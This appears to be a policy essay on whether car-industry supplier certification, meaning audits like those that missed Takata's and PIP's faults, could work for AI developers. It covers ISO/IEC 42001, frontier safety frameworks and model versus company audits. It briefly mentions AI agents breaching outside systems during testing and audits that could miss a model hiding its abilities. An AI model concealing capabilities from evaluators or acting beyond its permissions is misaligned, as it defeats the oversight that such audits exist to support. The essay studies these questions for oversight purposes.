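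Before the next visit, in November 2011, staff realised they might have to show that the plant had a central safety committee, which it did not. A superintendent suggested telling the auditor that the inflator managers made up the committee and using the weekly staff meeting as evidence. A colleague objected, mainly because the answer might not be convincing enough to stop the auditor asking for more.

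The Senate staff thought that stronger safety programmes, including outside auditing, might have dealt with these production problems much earlier. But if the plants were certified by then, outside auditors had already been visiting them every year.

Better manufacturing discipline would have solved only part of the problem, because a plant that follows an unsafe design exactly will still make unsafe inflators. By 2015 Takata had reached the preliminary view that years of heat and humidity could make the propellant deteriorate, and that the inflator's design affected the risk along with variations in manufacturing.

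The standard covers design, and Takata had a design review process. A panel commissioned by the company and chaired by former US transportation secretary Samuel Skinner examined that process. The panel thought it seemed "more of an exercise in completion than a rigorous quality evaluation", according to *Airbag Explosions*, a summary of the findings by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Takata might invite 100 people to a review, but typically only half a dozen came, and they did not always have the right expertise or authority. Products often passed with issues still open, and quality staff could stop production but could not veto a design at review. Takata also had no programme for finding problems in airbags already in cars, according to AP's *Takata panel finds problems with its air bag quality processes*.

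An auditor reading the minutes would have found that the reviews had taken place. The auditor would have needed expertise in inflators as well as in auditing to know who should have been in the room and whether the open issues were serious, and so to see that the reviews achieved little. The equivalent at an AI developer is the meeting that decides whether a model is safe to release. Judging whether the people there asked the right questions about the evaluation results is much harder than confirming that the meeting happened, and far fewer people could do it.

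### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had a certified quality system. European law required an outside body to assess the system before PIP could sell its implants, and from 1997 that body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. PIP's approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel of its own. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after a rise in reported ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

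TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted having staff hide the unapproved gel from the auditors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of the fraud and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to test implants. French courts have reached different conclusions about whether it was negligent.

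The auditors could have caught PIP from its business records alone. PIP sold tens of thousands of implants a year, and its invoices would have shown far too little approved gel to fill them. But TÜV Rheinland did not examine those records. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a body like TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to examine business records, make unannounced visits or test devices unless it has evidence that something may be wrong. This rule is odd from a patient's point of view, because PIP hid the gel to keep such evidence from auditors.

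European rules now require surprise audits of medical-device makers at least once every five years, and the auditors must test product samples. The car industry still gives its suppliers months of notice, so a hose plant secretly using cheap rubber would have plenty of time to hide it. The plant also pays for its own audits, as PIP did. Researchers tested this arrangement in an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

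### What defenders of certification can say

Cases like PIP are bound to make certification look bad, because newspapers report its failures and not its successes. If an auditor's question leads the hose plant to buy a second gauge, and the gauge catches a batch of loose fittings, nobody counts the accidents that didn't happen. Two scandals are therefore not enough reason to dismiss certification. This bias is less of a problem in studies that compare groups of companies, because prevented defects appear there as a lower rate of rejected deliveries or failed inspections. Gray and colleagues found such a difference in inspections, but Blessner and colleagues found no overall difference in deliveries.

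Defenders can add that fraud defeats product tests too. A 2016 follow-up by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff describes a 2005 memo in which Takata engineer Bob Schubert listed eight changes that colleagues had made to test reports before sending them to a customer. Some of the changes made failing results appear to meet the customer's specification. In 2010, according to an internal presentation, Takata's Japanese office altered poor results for an experimental inflator and reported good ones to Honda.

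Takata said that the altered data had no link to the defects behind the recalls, and that the experimental inflator never went into production. But in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion. Volkswagen deceived regulators by fitting its cars with software that detected emissions tests.

So a buyer who distrusts certificates can't simply ask the supplier for test results instead. But product tests have an advantage over audits because they can be done without the manufacturer knowing. A laboratory can buy a brake hose from a shop and burst it, and anyone who had tested the gel in a PIP implant from a hospital's stock could have found that it was the wrong kind. An auditor has to visit the factory to see how it works, and the company will almost always know about the visit.

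The best argument for certification may be that most bad parts don't come from fraud. In 2012, workers at Takata's Monclova plant assembled some inflators with the wrong parts, and three carmakers later recalled more than 350,000 vehicles. The company said the parts bins stood too close together. No one had any reason to hide the bins, and a competent auditor walking along the line could have noticed the problem. Certifying AI developers would probably help most with mistakes like this, such as a team running its safety tests on last week's version of a model because two files had similar names. It would help much less with a developer that had decided to mislead its auditor.

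## Standards and safety frameworks that AI developers can be audited against

The second premise of the argument from cars to AI is that a shared standard exists and requires the right things. AI has a shared standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and several leading developers are certified to it. But it applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. Newer laws and the developers' own frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks, deal directly with the most capable models. Most of these laws and frameworks require no outside audit, and a developer can change its own framework.

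### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that it has the same layout as ISO 9001, with the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. A company has to work out who and what its AI work affects, get its top managers to adopt an AI policy, plan for risks, provide people and resources, carry out the work as planned, measure the results and correct what goes wrong. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these clauses into requirements that an auditor could check one at a time, producing 159 questions.

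An annex adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a voice-agent company's account of its own certification, lists the nine groups they fall into:

- AI policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- assessing impacts
- the life cycle of AI systems
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
- relations with suppliers and customers

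The company decides which controls its risks call for and records its choices in a statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

The standard requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong with the company's AI work and what the company will do about it. The impact assessment covers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups or society. If a chatbot gives out wrong drug doses, for example, the risk assessment might deal with lawsuits and lost customers, and the impact assessment with harm to patients.

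The standard sets no limit that the company must meet in either assessment. Dhiman notes that it leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A developer could therefore identify a danger, judge it acceptable, record its reasons and still conform. A brake hose plant also writes its own risk analysis, but it can't decide that 3,000 psi is an acceptable burst pressure when the safety standard requires 5,000.

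ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, not of IATF 16949. It does not yet have a widely adopted supplement for companies that train the most capable models.

### The rules for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out how certification bodies must audit AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, presents the two standards side by side.

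The three-year audit cycle is much like the car industry's. In the second stage of the first audit, auditors check that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. This would be useful if those policies included the developer's frontier safety framework, because an outsider would then be checking whether the developer does what it promised.

Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, plus 24 hours of relevant training and some auditing experience. The team as a whole must understand the technologies it audits, including machine learning, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

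One year's experience may be enough for an auditor to check whether a developer keeps records of its tests, but probably not to judge whether those tests could have detected a model that hides what it can do. Certification bodies can bring in technical experts, but the experts work under an auditor's direction and are not allowed to act as auditors.

Independence rules bar a certification body from advising its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits. The rules specifically forbid relabelling an internal audit as an inspection or assessment.

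Secrecy could be a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a hose plant. Before the audit, the company must declare any material that it will not show because it is confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the company grants access. This gives the auditor some power to insist on access, although a certification body that insists too often may lose the client.

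The general rules are stricter than the car industry's on suspension, because they make a suspended certificate temporarily invalid, whereas a suspended automotive certificate remains valid. They are looser on deadlines, because the certification body sets the time allowed for fixing a fault. NABCB's checklist includes a note that most suspensions should last no more than six months.

The first certificates came before these rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's a month later. These certificates may be sound, but the auditors would have worked from the general rules, without common AI-specific rules or an agreed minimum of AI experience.

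### What a certificate does not show

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that any model is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A developer may therefore advertise that its management system is certified but may not put a certification mark on a model.

EY CertifyPoint certified Google's quality system to ISO 9001 in its *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026), but states there that the certificate is not meant to express any form of assurance on Google's performance. It gives the limits of sample-based audits as the reason.

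An accident with a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023 shows what an audit of this kind can miss. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath. Surve and colleagues trace this to several failures: the vehicle had lost track of the pedestrian, its control software chose an unsafe response, and remote staff could not step in before it finished pulling over.

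An auditor of the company's management system could have asked whether anyone had considered what the car should do after a collision and whether staff had practised intervening, but finding out what the car would do required testing it.

Surve and colleagues also tried to measure how far conformity can differ from good practice. They invented a company running a fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored its answers to their audit questions. It conformed on 89.9% of them, but only 34.3% of the conforming answers met their definition of high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions, the figure ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company was made up, these numbers show only that a company can pass nearly everything with fairly weak practices, not how common this is.

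Some assessment schemes examine the AI system itself. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied a scheme from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to a program that recognises emotions in faces. They found that the program lacked the test data needed to check whether it worked equally well across ages and ethnic groups. Technical testing then found further problems, including inconsistent performance. The check was not independent, because they had rebuilt the system themselves, but it found problems in the product that an audit of the organisation might have missed.

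### Which developers hold certificates, and for what

The scopes of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates vary widely. LRQA's *ISO 42001 2023 Certificate* (2026) covers ANS, a British cloud services company, in its role as a user of Microsoft's Copilot tools. ANS and a company that trains its own models can both say they are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, although their audits would have had very little in common.

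Among the large developers, OpenAI describes the broadest scope for its AI management system. According to its *Security & privacy* page, the system covers the models and products OpenAI offers to consumers and businesses, and the company counts as both a producer and a provider of AI. The page carries a certification badge but does not name the certification body. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) covers security and privacy audits but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so customers can't use it to check whether the certification covers a particular product.

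Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and named Schellman, an American firm, as the certification body. The announcement describes policies, testing and oversight but does not define the certificate's scope. The certificate itself is available through Anthropic's online Trust Center. Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. This suggests that the certificate covers those products, but does not show whether it also covers the training of the models behind them. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the credential but gives no further information about its scope.

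The cloud companies list the products their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and a separate certificate covers Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Mastermind, which is accredited in the United States, issued both the first certificate (Microsoft, 2025) and the second. Google Cloud lists its cloud platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. AWS's certificate covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe when the company announced it. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* names Schellman as the certification body.

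How far do these scopes reach into the work that determines whether a model is safe?

Training probably falls inside OpenAI's scope, because the company names its models and its role as a producer, a role that in ISO's vocabulary includes design and development. It is less clear whether the scope for cloud services such as Bedrock and Azure AI Foundry covers training, because both offer models that other companies trained. An auditor can examine how Amazon or Microsoft selects, hosts and monitors such a model without seeing how its developer trained it.

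Neither a list of products on sale nor the developer's role as producer and provider obviously covers internal use. A developer may use a new model to write its own code for months before any customer sees it, and the model could do harm in that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors look at internal use as part of examining the developer as a whole.

None of the companies' public descriptions mentions decisions about severe risks, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor could argue that the scope should include these decisions, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Certification bodies must keep audit information confidential unless the client makes it public. Microsoft makes audit reports on its certified services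 available through an online portal, but where a developer does not make this information public, outsiders can't tell whether an auditor has made that argument or what resulted.

An audit result is hard to interpret on its own. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, whereas auditors at car parts plants have typically recorded several. AWS may run an unusually good system, and the auditors may also have had less to check against, since companies rarely fail requirements they have largely set themselves.

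### Rules aimed at the most capable models

Frontier safety frameworks specify the dangers that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves undefined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. A typical framework lists a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous in each area. It also sets out how the developer will test for those capabilities, which safeguards the developer will add if it finds them, and who decides on release. These details are much closer to what a safety auditor would want to examine than a general requirement to manage AI risks.

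Governments have begun to build on these frameworks. The table compares them, and the laws that refer to them, with the two certifiable standards.

| Document | Who wrote it | Binding force | Subject matter | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATF 16949 | Carmakers and their trade associations | Condition of supplying many carmakers | Quality management at car parts plants | Yearly audits by recognised certification bodies |
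| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards committee | Voluntary; published December 2023 | Management of AI in any organisation | Yearly audits by certification bodies, if the company wants a certificate |
| EU AI Act, Article 17, and draft standard prEN 18286 | EU legislators; European standards bodies for the draft | Legal duty from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | Mostly the provider's own assessment; an outside body for some systems |
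| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, after consulting developers and others | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties; published July 2025 | Transparency and copyright; severe risks for the most capable models | EU AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators | Law in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks for catastrophic risk; incident reports | Reports to the state; no compulsory audit |
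| New York's RAISE Act | State legislators | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Reports to the state; no compulsory audit |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The developer itself | Voluntary, except where a law requires the developer to follow its own | Severe risks from the developer's most capable models | Whatever the developer arranges or the law adds |

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act most closely resembles the car-industry audit of a hose plant. It requires a documented quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. For certain biometric systems, an outside body may have to assess both the quality system and the product's technical documentation, then return for periodic audits, which is the same combination the car industry uses for hoses.

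But Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and not to general-purpose models as such. A developer that sold a recruitment tool built on its model would need the quality system for the tool, but could train the model without applying that system to it.

The duty also does not apply yet. According to Dhiman, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

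The standard that should spell out the duty, prEN 18286, has also been slow to arrive. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, released it for public comment in October 2025. Autischer and colleagues explain that once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption, so a developer that passes an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could still have to prepare for one against prEN 18286.

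The EU's Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for severe risks, send it to the EU's AI Office and report on each of their most capable models. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories did not write these requirements alone, but they still fill in much of the detail, including which levels of risk they will accept.

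SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and describe how they use outside assessors. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding and gives an auditor a definite text to check against. But the developer still chooses what the framework requires and can change it without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

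### Who writes the requirements

Carmakers wrote IATF 16949 because they had to put the parts in their cars. A hose plant writes many of its own procedures, including its control plans, but its hoses' required burst pressure comes from a safety standard and their dimensions from the customer's drawing. If the plant finds a requirement too hard to meet, it can ask the carmaker for an exception, but it can't change the requirement itself.

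An AI developer can change its own safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, committed the company to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without action by governments or the rest of the industry. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it believes all developers should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

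Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worrying. He feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to stop regardless of competitors matters only when competitors keep going, so Anthropic had withdrawn it just when it might have had an effect.

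Anthropic's argument may well be correct, which is why relying on a framework that only one company has to follow is a problem. A hose plant that spends money on better gauges isn't at much of a disadvantage, because carmakers require the same of its competitors. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons, by contrast, may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requirements set by an outside body for all developers would reduce that pressure and prevent developers from lowering their own standards.

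The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have prevented the change. When Anthropic announced the certificate, it said the certification built on existing work that included the Responsible Scaling Policy. But a certified company may revise its policies if it follows its own procedures. An auditor could have checked whether the right people approved the new version and whether staff knew about it. The company could therefore have passed an audit against the old promise in January and another against the new one in March.

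A supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 could set fixed requirements, as IATF 16949 does for ISO 9001. The certification rules already allow for one. According to NABCB's checklist, auditors may check controls beyond those in the standard's annex, and a scheme may require other documents. But AI has no group of customers, or anyone else with influence over developers, to write the supplement and insist on it.

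### One requirement that an auditor could check

Suppose such a group wanted a rule on corrective action after a failed safety test. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires companies to correct nonconformities, deal with their causes and check that the remedy worked. But it doesn't define a bad test result as a nonconformity. A team could treat the result as useful information, make a few changes and carry on towards the release. A stricter clause might read as follows:

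> Before a safety test begins, the developer shall record the limit that the model must meet and shall not relax it for that model afterwards. If the model misses the limit, the developer shall:
>
> (a) within one working day, restrict use of the model, inside and outside the company, to people working on the failure;
>
> (b) within 15 days, find the cause and check whether other models share it;
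>
> (c) correct the cause and repeat the test with material that was not used in the correction;
>
> (d) lift the restriction only when a named person who is not responsible for the release date approves this in writing.

A hypothetical developer requires its model to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. In the first test, the model refuses 940. The developer trains it further and repeats the test a week later, and this time it refuses 996. The developer releases the model, and an auditor arrives some months afterwards.

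The auditor should start from the logs of every test run, because the developer's list of failures may be incomplete. If the logs contain five runs and the report mentions two, the auditor asks about the other three. The version history of the document that sets the limit should show that the limit was already 990 before the first run. If somebody changed it from 930 to 990 after the release, that would be a serious finding.

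For part (a), the auditor needs the access records for the week after the failure. The developer might have withheld the model from customers while 400 of its own engineers kept using it to write code. That would breach the clause, and the engineers may not have known about the failure.

The auditor needs more judgement to assess the explanation of the cause. "The model needed more safety training" explains about as little as blaming a careless operator at the crimping press. A better explanation might be that a filter meant to remove malicious code from the training data had also removed the examples of refusing to write it. The auditor could then ask which other models the developer trained with the same filter, and whether anyone had retested them.

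If the developer had trained the model on the 1,000 requests used in the second test, the score of 996 might show only that the model had learned those requests. The auditor would compare the test material with the training data, or have an expert do it, and ask for a result on requests the model had never seen. It would also help to ask the person who lifted the restriction whether they have ever refused to lift one and, if so, what happened next.

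A scheme would also have to treat breaches of this clause as major nonconformities. Under the general certification rules, a company with a minor nonconformity can get its certificate once the certification body accepts its plan to correct the fault. If the nonconformity is major, the certification body must first verify the correction.

The auditor could judge from this evidence whether the developer responded properly to missing its limit, but not whether 990 was the right limit or whether even ten successful requests could do serious damage. In the car industry, the auditor never has to settle the equivalent question, because someone other than the plant has already specified how much pressure the hose must withstand.

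## Auditing the developer as a whole or assessing each model

In the example of the failed safety test, the access records show how the developer behaves, while the score of 996 out of 1,000 describes one model. A certificate could cover either the developer or the model, and a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model.

### What an assessor could examine

The narrowest option is to assess the model alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) limits the term "model" to the trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture, which is the structure of calculations that the weights fit into. A deployed system is the model plus everything the developer has added to it, such as standing instructions, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools for searching the web or running code. Customers usually use a system, though they tend to call it a model. Developers'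 safety documents have also used the terms inconsistently. OpenAI called its document for GPT-3 a model card but has used "system card" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that are not part of the model.

An assessor could also examine a process, meaning repeated work such as testing for dangerous capabilities or deciding on a release. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors mostly examine processes. The broadest option is to assess the whole company, including all its processes, models, systems, staff, computers and security.

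Which developers to cover and what to examine are separate questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of property that could determine which developers have duties: the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact, such as how many businesses use it. A law could select developers by size and still require them to have every model tested.

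### How a good test result can mislead

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues in detail for examining the company. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose an auditor has thoroughly tested a developer's public chatbot and found that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. That finding could mislead in four ways.

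The chatbot may be the developer's best-behaved product. Developers keep many models, including saved versions from different stages of training, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the products they sell. This developer might have trained most of the refusals out of a version made for a security firm. The paper uses the term "portfolio blindness" for overlooking these other models.

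The settings around the model may change after the test, which is known as configuration drift. Engineers might loosen a filter because it blocked too many harmless questions, or give the chatbot a tool that runs code. The risk could then be much higher, even though the weights are the ones the auditor tested.

Safe parts may combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to write a program for breaking into a bank but answer 30 innocent-looking questions that each deal with one step. Software that splits the job, sends the questions separately and assembles the answers could then produce the program. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly low-risk.

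A developer may protect its product better than its own computers. It might check every customer's identity and watch for abuse, but have weak passwords on the servers that store the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

These errors need different remedies. Auditors could deal with changed settings and unsafe combinations without examining the whole company, by testing the deployed system instead of the bare model and retesting it when it changes. But however well they tested the chatbot, they wouldn't learn about a version they had never heard of or about the passwords on the weight servers.

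The company audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes is also much broader than a car-parts audit. It covers models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, so the auditors would test models as well as read meeting minutes. They would examine hardware partly because training and running models both use chips. A developer that can't account for a month of its computing may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or may not know what its own staff are doing. PIP's auditors could similarly have compared the gel the company bought with the implants it sold.

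### Models that never go on sale

A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, unlike a faulty brake hose, which can't cause a crash while it is still in the plant's warehouse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. A review that begins when a developer wants to sell a model comes too late to prevent such breaches.

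One answer is to assess the model earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking the US Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). But somebody outside the company would have to know that the model exists. A developer applies for approval of a product because it wants to sell it, but it has no such reason to mention an internal tool, so outsiders would probably need a wider audit of the company to find one.

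### Regulating companies instead of models

Rules aimed at models can miss other risks too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that US law on frontier risks should apply to large developers, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Part of their argument concerns coverage. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. This is a good reason not to define dangerous models by the size of their training runs. It matters less for certification, because a scheme could use any basis to decide which developers to cover and still require tests of all their models.

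The more relevant part is about risks that don't come from any one model's properties. A foreign government might steal a training method and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems the developer relies on for safety, or the developer might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but someone who could use them together might get much further than with either alone.

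They compare banks with drug companies to show when it makes sense to regulate the firm. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas nothing a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory usually makes it more dangerous. A brake hose is like the drug, but a model running on the developer's own servers is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change its filters and tools at any time.

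The comparison works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the copies or control what people add to them, so good management afterwards helps much less. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists open-weight models among the risks that are hard to address by governing companies.

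Ball and Ramakrishnan also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers are not independent support for looking at the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require. They mention independent safety auditors for especially risky decisions as one possibility, without endorsing it. They also concede that regulating the largest developers would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller ones.

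### The case for assessing each model

Someone who uses AI to design a weapon uses a particular model, and the harm depends partly on what that model can do. Models from one developer can differ greatly, as the example of the agent and the biology model assumes, but a certificate for the whole developer doesn't distinguish between them.

A developer can also keep perfect records for an unsafe model. Suppose it runs every test in its framework, keeps all the logs and has the right person sign the release, but none of the tests can detect one of the model's dangerous abilities. The auditor would find the same paperwork as for a safe model. Goemans and colleagues, who regard governance of the company as a "foundational layer", warn that it can turn into box-ticking. The obvious remedy is for someone else to test the model with different methods.

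Some people want each model assessed before every major release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In August 2026 ARI reported that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Judging each model is therefore possible in practice, but if nobody publishes the criteria, developers can't prepare for the decision and outsiders can't tell whether it was sound.

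In the US states, by contrast, the most pro-regulatory bills have made little progress, while laws closer to existing industry practice have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports this in its comparison of state bills with international approaches up to June 2026.

Supporters of approval often use aviation as an example. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US aviation regulator issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for making duplicates of it. Aircraft need both because a factory can build a good design badly. Copies of a model version are identical, so a production certificate would add little, and the regulator's work would consist almost entirely of approving the version itself. The aviation example therefore supports assessing models more than it supports certifying the organisation that copies them.

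Approval before release is difficult mainly because a model's abilities depend partly on what people do with it afterwards. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to get more out of the same model: giving it more computing power for each task, connecting it to better tools and software, and combining it with restricted material such as classified data. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Someone who tested only the language model might have underestimated what it could find with these tools.

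A defender of model assessment can reply that these additions work best on a strong model. Big Sleep used a model at or near the frontier, so the model still largely determines how much danger the additions can create. Goemans and colleagues accept that model assessment remains necessary and argue that other kinds of oversight should complement it. They reason that as ordinary models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best models still set the upper limit.

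### The FDA's attempt to clear trusted companies

The US FDA has already tried shifting its attention from products to companies. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert for companies that make software that counts as a medical device in its own right, such as an app that looks for irregular heart rhythms. It did so because it thought a law from 1976 was a poor fit for products that change so often. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

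The FDA planned to assess how each company designed, tested and maintained its software. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each new product, and the FDA would then monitor how the product performed in use. Only nine companies took part, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires US agencies to get special approval before asking ten or more parties for the same information.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that the agency first went back to products it had already reviewed to test whether a summary of the company appraisal could replace some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with a detailed account of the appraisal, or with a bare statement that the company was precertified if they weren't expected to examine the basis for it. Medium-length summaries, however, raised more questions than they answered.

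The FDA then tried the method on new products from volunteers. It compared its normal review with a mock application built from the company appraisal and a shorter product review. Every product still went through the traditional process, and the experiment did not affect whether any product could go on sale. The pilot therefore did not test what would happen if the FDA relied on its trust in a company.

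The pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. The FDA couldn't require participants to provide more information than existing law already demanded. It could also use only one approval route, which was for new types of device, and few products qualified. Any special requirements it set for a participant's product under that route would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The FDA concluded that it needed a new law. RAPS found an expert who felt vindicated, having warned early on that the agency lacked the authority. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* criticized the agency for giving only a high-level idea of the law it wanted.

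Apart from these legal problems, which don't bear on whether judging companies works, the FDA concluded that a company appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It thought separate reviews were especially valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to determine where an appraisal alone would be enough. The agency had set up the pilot hoping to rely more on companies, so it had little reason to understate what the appraisals could do.

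A frontier model is novel almost by definition, and its developer often can't rule out severe risks in advance. If the FDA would not clear a moderately risky medical app just because it trusted the company, clearing a frontier model on that basis would be hard to justify.

The FDA found company appraisals useful for reducing repetition. If three products go through the same testing process, reviewers don't need to study the process three times. The FDA also learned more from data on how well processes worked over time than from written procedures alone. It collected 250 possible indicators and measures and sorted them into nine groups that included complaints, defects and rollbacks, where a company returns to an earlier version of its software. A car supplier's scorecard serves much the same purpose.

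An AI scheme could easily repeat the FDA's mistake of starting its early appraisals before fixing its criteria. The FDA wanted to see what companies did first, and the results were then too vague to support decisions about products.

### Why carmakers need two approvals for cybersecurity

UN Regulation 155, an international rule on protecting vehicles from hackers, requires an assessment of both the company and the product. The current text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, and then needs approval for each vehicle type. The certificate lasts at most three years. Italy's guidance, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), sets out separate workflows for the certificate and the approval.

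To get the certificate, the carmaker must show that it has processes for finding, assessing and dealing with cyber risks, from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. It must also keep watching for attacks on vehicles already in use and report on this at least once a year. A government-appointed approval authority issues the certificate and can check at any time whether the carmaker still meets the requirements.

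For each vehicle type, the carmaker assesses the risks to the design, adds protections and tests them. The authority or its technical service then examines the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated as high. Even if the carmaker has a valid management certificate, the authority must refuse approval if, for example, the carmaker left out a listed threat or did not test its protections properly.

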